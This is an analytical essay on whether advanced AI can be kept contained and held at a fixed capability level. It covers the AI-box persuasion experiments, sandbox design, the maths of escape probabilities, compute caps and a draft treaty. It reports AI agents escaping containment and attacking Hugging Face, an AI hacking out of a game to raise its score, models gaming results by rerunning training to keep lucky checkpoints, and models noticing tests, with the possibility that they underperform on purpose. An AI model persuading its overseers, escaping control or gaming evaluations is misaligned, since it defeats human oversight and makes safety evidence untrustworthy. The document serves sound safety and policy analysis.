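In 2002, Yudkowsky tested whether a person could resist an AI that asked to be released. He played the AI and another person played the gatekeeper, in a private text chat that lasted at least two hours. The gatekeeper could keep saying no, but had to keep talking. Yudkowsky could not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper had to release the AI voluntarily, so tricking him into typing certain words did not count. If he refused, Yudkowsky paid him $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. The players agreed in advance only on secrecy and the minimum time, but Yudkowsky says he kept to all these limits.

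Both gatekeepers let him out. Yudkowsky's essay *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* reports three more games, for which people had offered stakes of thousands of dollars. He won one, lost two and then stopped, because he didn't like the person he became when he was losing. He has never published the transcripts. He thought if people knew what he had said, they would insist it wouldn't have worked on them. He did say that there was no clever trick and that he "just did it the hard way".

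Three wins in five games is very little evidence, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample of people, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and they were volunteers interested in AI risk. Without the transcripts, nobody can tell whether Yudkowsky won with arguments that would work on a real guard. He might, for example, have argued that the gatekeeper should concede so that people would take the danger of AI more seriously, which would be no reason to release a real AI.

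The rules also made the game unrealistic, in some ways favoring the AI player and in others the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper had to accept that a cure for cancer worked if the AI player said it did, and could not consult anyone else, whereas a real guard could test the cure, ask a colleague or leave the room. But a real AI could offer cures that worked and talk to many guards for months, and it might be much more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

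Other people have had mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, Tuxedage played once as the gatekeeper and once as the AI, and won both times. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes the AI player losing to a gatekeeper who behaved like a bureaucracy, citing rules and checking with colleagues until time ran out. But the gatekeeper also gave the AI access to the databases of 500 hospitals and live video from people's phones, and allowed a release of nanobots. Yudkowsky's rules count this as a win for the gatekeeper, but in reality these concessions would have been a disaster.

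These games show that not everyone can keep saying no, but they can't show how often a trained guard would give in.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater think persuasion is an unreliable way for an AI to escape, because it may fail and the person may report the attempt. They recommend requiring several people to approve an action, or dividing a secret among them so that nobody can use it alone. If an AI has a 10% chance of persuading any one guard, its chance of persuading three particular guards is one in a thousand, provided their decisions are independent.

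If any three of twenty guards can approve a release, and the AI can try all twenty, its chance rises to about 32%. It would also have to try many people without anyone raising the alarm, so RAND's point about detection applies here. But the guards' decisions would probably not be independent, because an argument that convinces one may convince others, and people find it easier to approve something their colleagues have already approved. Yudkowsky suggested testing a committee of gatekeepers but left that to other people.

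Several guards also protect only the exit that they are guarding. The agents that escaped in 2026 did not need anyone's permission.

### A container for testing

Babcock and colleagues defend containment only as a tool for testing. In their 2016 paper, they imagine an AI that learns to play Super Mario Brothers and tries to get the highest possible score. It discovers bugs that let it run its own code inside the game, as some human players have done. It then breaks into the computer running the game to get an even higher score, and may later discover the internet. Ten years later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for a similar reason.

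Besides keeping the AI off the internet, a container for such tests has to do several things that an air gap does not. It should stop the AI from altering its own logs, prevent communication between separate tests, restore the hardware to a clean state after each test, and let researchers run a test again and get the same result.

Babcock and colleagues found no existing product that met all their requirements. In 2017 they reported that every major sandboxing product they examined had a critical flaw within the previous two years. They therefore propose nesting several different barriers, with alarms that go off when the AI gets through the first. They also want many independent experts to review the design over a long period.

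In their view, an AI that had learned what people value and helped its developers find and fix its faults would not need a container. Developers are unlikely to build such an AI on the first attempt, so they need somewhere safe to test early versions.

When a test of this kind ends, developers can release an AI that passed and repair or switch off one that failed. Under indefinite containment, people would rely every day on an AI that nobody had trusted enough to release.

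## How does a small chance of escape add up over decades?

Each year of containment gives an AI another chance to escape. Suppose the yearly escape risk, the probability of at least one escape in a year given none before, is a constant h. The chance of no escape in a given year is then 1 − h, and the chance of no escape in T years is the product of the yearly chances, (1 − h)^T.

| Yearly escape risk | No escape in 10 years | No escape in 50 years | No escape in 100 years |
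|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | Under 0.01% |

Nobody has measured h for an AI container, so any such figures for AI are illustrations, not forecasts. Ozer, Erenay and Berber simulated incidents like the attack on Hugging Face in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026), but they chose the inputs themselves and note that there is no real-world frequency to check the results against. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) includes a branch for failed containment but leaves others to estimate its probability.

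A limit that sounds strict can allow a lot of risk over time. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios of AI development, has suggested capping the existential risk that each frontier company may take, for example at 1% a month. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) calculates that 1% a month comes to about 11% in a year. After ten years at the cap, it would be 70%. Gan considers the cap for a period of rapid development lasting at most 30 months, not as a permanent arrangement.

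The same formula appears in work on human extinction. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) points out that for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving for a billion years, extinction risk must be no more than about two in a million per century. He also doubts that people today can do much about the risks of distant centuries. Containment has this problem on a smaller scale, since most of the people who set up a container would retire long before its 50th year.

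### More systems, more chances

If n systems are in separate containers and each has the same independent risk h of escaping each year, the chance that none escapes in T years is (1 − h)^(nT). At a risk of 1% a year, the chance of 50 years without an escape drops from 61% with one system to under 1% with ten.

Category A prisoners in England and Wales show the same effect. At the estimated rate of one escape for every 3,600 prisoner-years, one prisoner held for 50 years would have almost a 99% chance of staying inside. But the whole system had two escapes in 29 years, or about 0.069 a year, and at that rate it would have only about a 3% chance of going 50 years without one. If the count starts in 1994, to include Whitemoor and Parkhurst, there were at least four incidents, and the chance drops to about 0.1%.

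These figures include escapes in which the police quickly recaptured the prisoner. HMPPS counted 26 escapes of all kinds in the two years to March 2026, and six of those prisoners were still free 30 days later. If the same share of Category A escapes lasted that long, the yearly risk of a lasting escape would be about 1.6%, and the chance of 50 years without one would be about 45%. Catching three-quarters of escapees quickly is therefore as good as preventing three-quarters of escapes, provided they do no serious harm before they are caught. The prison figures don't show whether anyone could recapture an escaped AI.

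For AI, the number of runs may matter more than the number of years. Anthropic found about one incident in 23,500 test runs in its first review. At that rate, the chance of at least one incident passes 50% after about 16,000 runs, however long they take.

The number of systems may also grow. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models civilisations in which many separate parties hold a technology that could destroy their civilisation. If a civilisation has an even chance of lasting 600 years with a constant number of holders, the 600 years falls to about 190 when that number grows by 1% a year.

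All of this assumes that escapes are independent, but AI systems with the same weights in the same kind of container would tend to fail together. That makes an escape less likely but worse. If ten systems each have a 1% yearly risk and fail independently, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one gets out in a given year. If they share every flaw, the chance is 1%, but an escape would involve all ten.

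Shared flaws do more damage when developers rely on several barriers around one system. Two barriers that each fail in 1% of years, independently, will both fail in the same year about once in 10,000 years. If a tenth of each barrier's failures have a cause that affects both, both will fail in the same year about once in 900 years. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a paper on keeping space habitats running, makes the same point about identical backup units with the same software defect. It also stresses quick repairs, because while one unit is broken, everything depends on the other. In its example, there is a safety margin if repairs take a day, but not if they take a week. OpenAI took about six weeks to act after its staff first noticed agents on the internet.

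### What a clean record proves

ADX Florence has gone 32 years without an escape, but at the usual 95% level of confidence, that record is still consistent with a yearly escape risk of 9%. At that risk, the chance of 32 years without an escape would be about 5%, and the chance of no escape in the next 50 years would be under 1%.

Statisticians have a shortcut for this calculation called the rule of three. After n years without an escape, the highest yearly risk that the record can't rule out is the value of h for which (1 − h)^n is 5%. This is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet had a disaster with an operation and might think it was safe.

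The rule gives an upper limit, and the true risk is probably lower. Someone who starts by treating every value of h as equally likely would, after 32 clean years, estimate the chance of another 50 clean years at about 40%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also warns that combining several of these upper limits gives an overly pessimistic result.

Still, a developer would need 3,000 years of operation without an escape to show with the same confidence that the yearly risk was below 0.1%. A hundred containers could provide those years in 30, but only if they were alike and failed independently. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* notes that adding up the records of different designs, or of facilities that can fail together, does not give the same assurance.

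Aircraft makers face a harder version of this problem. Their software is supposed to run without a catastrophic failure for the lifetime of a whole fleet, which might be a billion flights, but they may make only about a thousand test flights before certification. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest that certifiers can still reasonably approve the software if they think it probably has no dangerous fault at all. If p is the probability that it has none, and q is the chance that faulty software fails on any one flight, then the chance of n flights without a failure is

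p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n.

The second part shrinks towards zero as the flights add up. The first part, p, stays the same however many there are.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a container has no flaw its AI could ever use, and that a flawed container has a 5% risk of escape each year. The chance of no escape is then about 54% after 50 years and still 50% after a thousand. A container known to have a 2.5% risk every year, which matches the first container's average risk at the start, would have a 28% chance of lasting 50 years and almost no chance of lasting a thousand.

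This is probably the best mathematical argument for fixing capability. Whether a container is flawless depends on the model inside it, since a stronger model may be able to use a flaw that a weaker one could not. Every increase in capability therefore requires a new estimate of p, which will usually be lower.

Rushby and colleagues also describe how confidence can grow in stages. At first, certifiers of a new aircraft need only enough confidence for perhaps six months with a few aircraft, not for its whole lifetime. If those months go well, they have better evidence for the next six with a larger fleet. AI developers could extend trust in a container in the same way, although this is much less attractive if they might not recover from the first failure.

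A long run of successful tests may also be weaker evidence of safety than it looks. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that people who treat tests as independent can become far too confident after many tests without failures. Under more cautious assumptions, further successful tests can eventually reduce confidence. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would produce this kind of misleading record, because its thousandth success would add little evidence to its first.

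### When could containment last forever?

If the yearly risk of escape is constant and above zero, the chance of containing an AI forever is exactly zero. In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) asked how anything, from a computer file to a civilisation, could have a chance of surviving indefinitely. For that chance to exist, the yearly risk has to keep falling, fast enough that its sum over infinitely many years is finite.

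This is because 1 − h is nearly equal to e^(−h) for a small yearly risk h. Multiplying the yearly chances that containment survives therefore means adding the risks in the exponent, so the chance that it survives forever is about e^(−X), where X is the total of the yearly risks. If X is infinite, that chance is zero. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) uses the same condition for the survival of humanity.

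If the prison system's risk of 0.069 a year halved every five years, the total risk over all future years would be 0.069 × 5 / ln 2, or about 0.5. The chance of never having another Category A escape would then be about 61%, or about 58% if the risk fell once a year instead of continuously. In either case, the total risk would equal that of seven or eight years at the starting level.

If the yearly risk falls towards zero more slowly, that may not be enough to prevent an eventual escape. For example, if the risk were 6.9% in the first year, half of that in the second, a third in the third and so on, the sum of the yearly risks would grow without limit and an escape would eventually be certain. But the sum would grow so slowly that the chance of no escape in a thousand years would still be about 59%. For AI policy, the difference between this and permanent containment matters little.

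A small risk that never goes away is a more practical problem. Eubanks gives the example of someone who protects data by making more and more copies, all of which a comet could still destroy. If the prison system's risk halved every five years but it also faced a constant risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of a thousand years without an escape would be a little over a fifth.

### Would the risk keep falling?

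The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains Bostrom's distinction between state risk, which comes from being in a dangerous situation and grows with the time spent in it, and step risk, which comes from moving to a new situation. Holding AI capability fixed removes the step risk of training stronger models but leaves the state risk of keeping the existing ones.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if risk depends only on the level of technology, stopping all technological progress keeps the risk constant, so catastrophe is eventually certain. They argue that faster progress often lowers the total risk, because it brings safer technology sooner and makes people rich enough to pay for safety. They accept that this may not hold when developing a technology is itself dangerous, as it may be with AI. A limit on AI capability also wouldn't have to stop safety research.

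Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that safety research continues during a pause and that each year of it cuts the remaining danger to 36% of what it was. If the danger started at 1% a month, the total risk from a permanent pause would be about 11%. If research instead took ten years to halve the danger, the total risk would be 82%. The result therefore depends heavily on how fast research reduces the danger. Gan derived the faster rate from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and admits that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

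The yearly chance of escape is likely to fall somewhat if the model stays the same, because a repaired flaw stays repaired as long as defenders leave the rest of the container alone. Over several decades, though, they would have to replace worn-out computers and update software, and each change could bring new flaws. People would also keep publishing better ways to attack computers, which a frozen model could use if its operators let it read new material or gave it new tools.

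Custodians may also relax when nothing happens, as the guards at Clinton did. If the yearly risk of escape starts at 0.1% but carelessness raises it by 5% each year, the chance of no escape is 81% after 50 years. After 100 years it is about 7%, compared with 90% if the staff stayed as careful as at the start.

Prison records suggest that risk can fall quickly for a while and then stop falling. HMPPS counted 1,301 prisoners who absconded from open prisons in the year to March 2004 and 88 in the year to March 2017, so the number halved about every three years. If that had continued, about 14 would have absconded in the latest year, but 78 did. Escapes levelled off in a similar way. Walking out of an open prison is very different from breaking out of a sandbox, but if AI containment followed the same pattern, it might last for decades but would eventually fail.

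If capability keeps rising, the risk may not fall. Better defences might halve it every five years while stronger models doubled it over the same period. A yearly escape risk that started at 6.9% would then stay at 6.9%, and the chance of no escape in 50 years would be only 3%. The risk could also grow. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a scenario in which AI speeds up economic growth and the yearly risk of extinction rises steadily as people get richer. If the yearly escape risk started at 0.1% and rose by 0.1 percentage points every year, the chance of no escape would be about 27% after 50 years and under 1% after 100.

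## Why might AI capability not stay at one level?

The argument's third premise is that AI capability will not stay fixed, because researchers will keep building more capable systems. Capability can also rise under a limit that every researcher obeys, and even in a model that nobody retrains.

### The most optimistic developer sets the level

Suppose several companies could each train a much stronger model, and all of them care only about what is good for the world. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that such a group would go ahead too often, a problem they call the unilateralist's curse. Each company has to estimate whether the stronger model would do more good than harm, and its estimate will be somewhat wrong. If each acts on its own judgement, a single company that is optimistic enough will train the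 model, even if stopping would be best.

A made-up example shows how much the number of companies matters. Suppose training the model is harmful, with a true value of −1, and each company's estimate of that value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A company goes ahead if its estimate is above zero, which happens about 16% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one company goes ahead is about 58% with five companies and 97% with twenty. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this with an auction, where the winner may have paid too much.

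A company that knows about the curse can correct for it. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the curse doesn't affect every group, because agents who know they are fallible act more cautiously. In the example, each of the five companies could wait until its estimate was above 0.8 instead of zero. The chance that any of them went ahead would then fall to about 17%, nearly what it was for a single company.

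Real AI companies read the same research and hire one another's staff, so their errors aren't independent, and this weakens the unilateralist's curse. But people who think frontier AI is too dangerous to build seldom start companies to build it, so those who decide whether to build it probably lean towards optimism. These decision-makers also want money and prestige, motives that Bostrom and colleagues left out to show that even altruists have the problem.

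According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pausing development, even unilaterally, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic explained that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive also saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

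Bostrom and colleagues responded to this problem by proposing a principle of conformity, which discourages anyone from going ahead alone. Anthropic had noticed the same problem but decided that stopping alone would achieve too little. Every other developer can reason the same way, and if they all do, none of them stops, even if they would all prefer to.

Anthropic was probably right that its competitors would soon catch up. Ho, Denain and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025). The best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, and the top ten, from several companies, were within about 0.2 units of one another. At that pace, the tenth-best model was about four months behind the best.

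### The same computation buys more every year

Since companies may not restrain themselves, a government could cap the number of operations anyone may use to train a model. Ho and colleagues' work gives an estimate of how fast capability would still rise under a constant cap. Their formula for a model's capability is

C = k log F + b,

where F is the number of operations used in training, k is how much extra computation helps, and b is the quality of the training methods. They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, which gave an average of 0.168. Given that k, they calculated b for other models and found that it rose by about 0.297 a year at the frontier. Developers therefore needed e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times less computation each year to reach the same capability.

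Under a cap of 10^26 operations, two years of sixfold gains would let developers build models that would take 3.6 × 10^27 operations with today's methods. To hold capability still, the government would have to cut the cap by a factor of 36, to about 2.8 × 10^24. The necessary cut depends heavily on how fast methods improve:

| Yearly gain from better methods | Cap needed after two years | Cap needed after five years |
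|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^23 |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10^23 | 9.5 × 10^19 |

With sixfold gains, the cap after five years would be low enough for one chip performing 10^15 operations a second to reach in about five months. A single chip is much harder for inspectors to find than a data centre full of them.

If the government left the cap at 10^26, capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half the pace without a cap. Ho and colleagues also roughly convert their scale to time horizons, which measure how long people take to do the tasks that a model can complete. By that conversion, the time horizons of models trained under the cap would triple each year.

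The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues got anything from no gain to a fiftyfold gain, depending on which of Meta's models they used. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of threefold, but puts the recent gain at between 16 and 60 times. It counts the least computation anyone has needed to reach a given level, including the later stages of training. This may be the more relevant figure for a cap, which has to stop people from catching up with a level others have already reached.

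However, some of that catching up would stop if nobody built stronger models, because it depends on distillation, the common practice of training a small model on a stronger one's answers. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that distillation explains most of the recent fall in the computation needed to run models.

Many improvements in method also help large models more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the hypothetical example of a technique that saves 10% at a small scale but makes a large model four times as efficient. He expects such differences to change estimates of yearly progress only slightly. But a government that kept lowering its cap would force developers back to scales where some of their best techniques barely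 worked, so it might not have to lower the cap as fast as the table suggests.

Small experiments suggest that AI training keeps getting more efficient. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than double each year. The experiments covered only published methods and the first stage of training, so frontier companies have probably gained more.

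A cap on computation might slow the discovery of better methods, because researchers need computation for their experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much computation went into developing 36 innovations used by Meta and DeepSeek. The computation needed for the more demanding ones doubled every year, but Barnett thought caps alone were unlikely to slow innovation much.

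### A limit on what models learn from text

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that companies agree on a different kind of limit, based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The loss is its average error on text it hasn't seen, so a lower loss means better predictions. No company would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

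A limit on loss would apply however a company achieved that loss, so better methods would not get around it as they can a cap on computation. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. The difference was largely due to reinforcement learning. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the two models are 0.74 units apart, which was about 16 months of progress at the frontier.

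Companies that reached a limit on loss would therefore have a reason to do more reinforcement learning. They could also use the wait to look for better training methods, as Lorica notes in summarising Anthropic's concerns. Those methods would be ready as soon as the limit rose or somebody broke it, and capability might then jump.

### How frozen weights gain ability

Even if a government went further and banned all new training, existing models could still become more capable. Ho and colleagues note that test scores often depend heavily on a model's instructions, the software around it and how much computation it uses while working. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) makes separate forecasts for agents with a little of this help and with a lot of it.

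Better tools are the simplest way to improve a frozen model. Programmers can let it keep notes, search documents or run its own code without changing its weights. Running it for longer also helps. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in one attempt out of 20. If it makes 50 independent attempts and somebody can recognise a correct answer, it has a 92% chance of solving the problem. A regulator who tested the model only once would most likely record that it could not solve the problem. There is probably a limit to what repetition can add, because more attempts don't help with a problem the model never gets right.

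More copies can also do things that a single copy can't, as OpenAI's agents showed in the attack on Hugging Face. AI companies can afford far more copies and computation than their customers can. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford as saying that companies use their own models with something like 10,000 times as much computation as the public does. That is a loose guess, but it suggests that two organisations with the same weights may have systems at very different capability levels.

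In July, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, which summarises how well an agent does on certain problems as people spend more on it. A regulator could use a similar measure to define a capability level for a particular budget. The budget would have to be set in operations instead of dollars, because a dollar buys more computation as chips get cheaper.

### When AI does the research

AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams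 Building AI* that the METR staff were confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the speed-up, and that they saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

METR's main estimate was that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement, though METR took no payment for the work.

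If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capability depends on computation as well as methods. If better methods had supplied half of the earlier progress, they would have to arrive three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computation to test their ideas, so if labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the output takes nine times the labour. After accounting for new ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers perhaps ten times as productive. The calculation relies on a very simple economic model, but staff have informally reported a similar figure of about 12.

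Epoch AI found much less evidence of AI doing research on its own. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which two models had to invent a new training method to match one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on a specialised chip. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at best 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and seemed to do so by copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

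Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the lucky ones. Claude Fable 5 described the repeats as being "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that probably remembered the human method did better but still did not match it.

The two findings are compatible. A company can move much faster if AI writes its code and runs its experiments while people choose the ideas. METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, whereas Epoch AI tested whether a model could do a whole project alone. Epoch AI's test covered only one project and used models that Anthropic and OpenAI had already released.

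AI may also be helping OpenAI improve its models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. However, OpenAI measured this on its own code, and the faster fall does not show that AI caused it.

A freeze on capability would stop AI from getting better at helping researchers, but they could keep using the AI they already had. If that AI doubled the rate at which methods improved, each year would bring two years' worth of gains, and the cap of 10^26 operations would have to fall by a factor of 36 every year to keep capability fixed.

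### Followers a few months behind

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's restrictions. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model is about as good at cybersecurity as the top closed models were six or seven months earlier. If that gap stays the same, a model as capable as the best ones on sale in July 2026 will be free to download in early 2027.

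Open-weight models limit what a leading company can achieve by stopping, even though they don't raise the frontier while they are behind it. If the company froze its models and contained them perfectly, others would be running equally capable models uncontained about half a year later. These followers would probably slow down as they got closer, since they could no longer learn from a stronger model, but nothing would make them stop at the company's level, and they might overtake it.

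### Can anyone tell what level a model has reached?

Enforcing a capability ceiling requires measuring capability, which has no agreed unit. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares existing measures with a thermometer. One degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale, but nobody knows whether ten points on an AI test mean the same improvement at the bottom of the scale as at the top. Models also have different strengths. Ho and colleagues use a single number for capability, but found that Anthropic's models did better at coding than that number predicted and worse on a test with images. A ceiling based on one number could allow a model that was unusually good at hacking and mediocre at everything else.

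Tests also become too easy. According to an Anthropic essay on the website 53AI, METR found that an early version of Claude Mythos could complete tasks that take people at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. Regulators can't use a test to determine how far a model exceeds the highest level the test can measure.

A model might also hide what it can do. To fail a test deliberately, it must first notice that it is being tested. The version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that AISI examined almost always considered that it might be in a test. AISI was not testing the model's ability, and the finding does not show that it performed badly on purpose. But regulators who relied on test scores would need a way to check that a model was doing its best.

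Regulators would also have to test unreleased models, because a ceiling that applied only to released models would miss the most capable ones. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than the ones they had released. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that progress was otherwise no faster than before. The acceleration became clear only when METR included Anthropic's internal models.

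Even with good access, people can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In August, Anthropic reported that its models had not crossed a threshold meant to give early warning that AI was speeding up research dangerously. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had written the threshold and had the best data, which suggests that an international inspector with less access would find such judgements even harder.

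Some warning is still possible. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. But their method raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations where nothing had changed, so a government could not safely shut down a company on that evidence alone. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research AI does, how well they oversee their agents and how they use their computation. These reports would help outsiders see progress coming, even if nobody could measure a model's ability exactly.

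### Could progress stop by itself?

Capability might also level off without any agreement, because AI companies run out of ideas or money. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that this was at least as plausible as continued exponential growth. METR had found that time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted METR's data with an S-shaped curve instead of an exponential one. An S-shaped curve steepens until its midpoint and then flattens. The midpoint of the best fit was 6 June 2025, so on that curve the fastest growth was already over.

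This type of curve is at half its final height at its midpoint, so the forecast implied that the best models would never reach more than twice the time horizon of June 2025. According to Ho and colleagues' conversion, o3, the best model available that June, could complete tasks that take people a little under two hours, which puts the limit below four hours. The forecast was wrong, because the early version of Claude Mythos reached at least 16 hours.

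Ge and colleagues did not present it as a firm prediction. They had only 15 models, and they accepted that their comparison with METR's curve was not entirely fair. In their second model of progress, the basic ability of language models improved quickly and then began to level off around the end of 2024. Around that time, developers learned to train models to reason step by step, which produced another burst of progress. This second burst would start to slow around June 2026, and after that only a new breakthrough could keep capability rising quickly.

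So far there is little sign of a slowdown. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. METR's work at Anthropic continued until the end of October. Epoch AI also attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, so the two groups broadly agree about the past, but they disagree about whether another breakthrough will follow. AI is doing a growing share of the research, which makes one more likely. Naam (2026) doubts in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that this will lead to runaway self-improvement, but one can share that doubt and still expect steady progress.

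Progress could also slow for economic reasons. Larger training runs might become too expensive for investors, and each new improvement takes more work to find. Such a plateau would have a major advantage over an agreement, because nobody could break it by cheating. But it might end when chips got cheaper or somebody had a good idea, and nobody could know in advance whether it was permanent or choose the capability level at which it happened. Existing models can get out of sandboxes, so a plateau at today's level would leave people with the same containment problem.

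### Changing the incentives

The claim that researchers will always push the frontier depends on their incentives, which governments can change. The unilateralist's curse depends on each company being free to act alone. In the earlier example, there was a 58% chance that at least one of five altruistic companies would train the harmful model. If at least three of the five had to approve it first, the chance would fall to 3%. Such a rule would also rarely block a good model, since a majority would approve a model as beneficial as this one was harmful 97% of the time.

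Companies might approve one another's models because they all profit from faster progress, so people who don't profit from it would have to be involved in approving models. But many companies seem willing to accept a limit that also binds their competitors. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators. OpenAI twice paused training on its own after its agents escaped, which shows that a leading company can stop for a while. Anthropic objects to pausing alone, but that objection would not apply if every company had to pause.

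Companies can also compete over safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens, but objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race too. Amodei wants a legal speed limit as well as voluntary action.

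A limit on the pace of AI development is much easier for companies to accept than a permanent ceiling on capability. A company that waits three months still expects to sell a better model afterwards, so it loses little if its competitors wait too. Under a permanent ceiling, it would have to give up selling better models, even as its researchers learned how to build them and the computation required fell. The reward for breaking the rule would keep growing, so governments would have to keep strengthening the incentives against it.

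## Could laws or treaties hold AI capability at one level?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is the most detailed plan for holding AI capability at one level. It is a draft treaty with commentary by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped anyone from training more capable AI, but people could keep using existing systems. The halt would be temporary, ending once researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

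### What the draft treaty would ban

AI improves through more computation and better methods, so the draft limits both. Countries would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations. Runs of 10^22 to 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Developers could train older models further, using at most 10^23 operations.

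Scher and colleagues set the main limit slightly below the frontier of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to that frontier, took about three times as many operations to train as the limit allows, and between 50 and 100 existing models exceeded it. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

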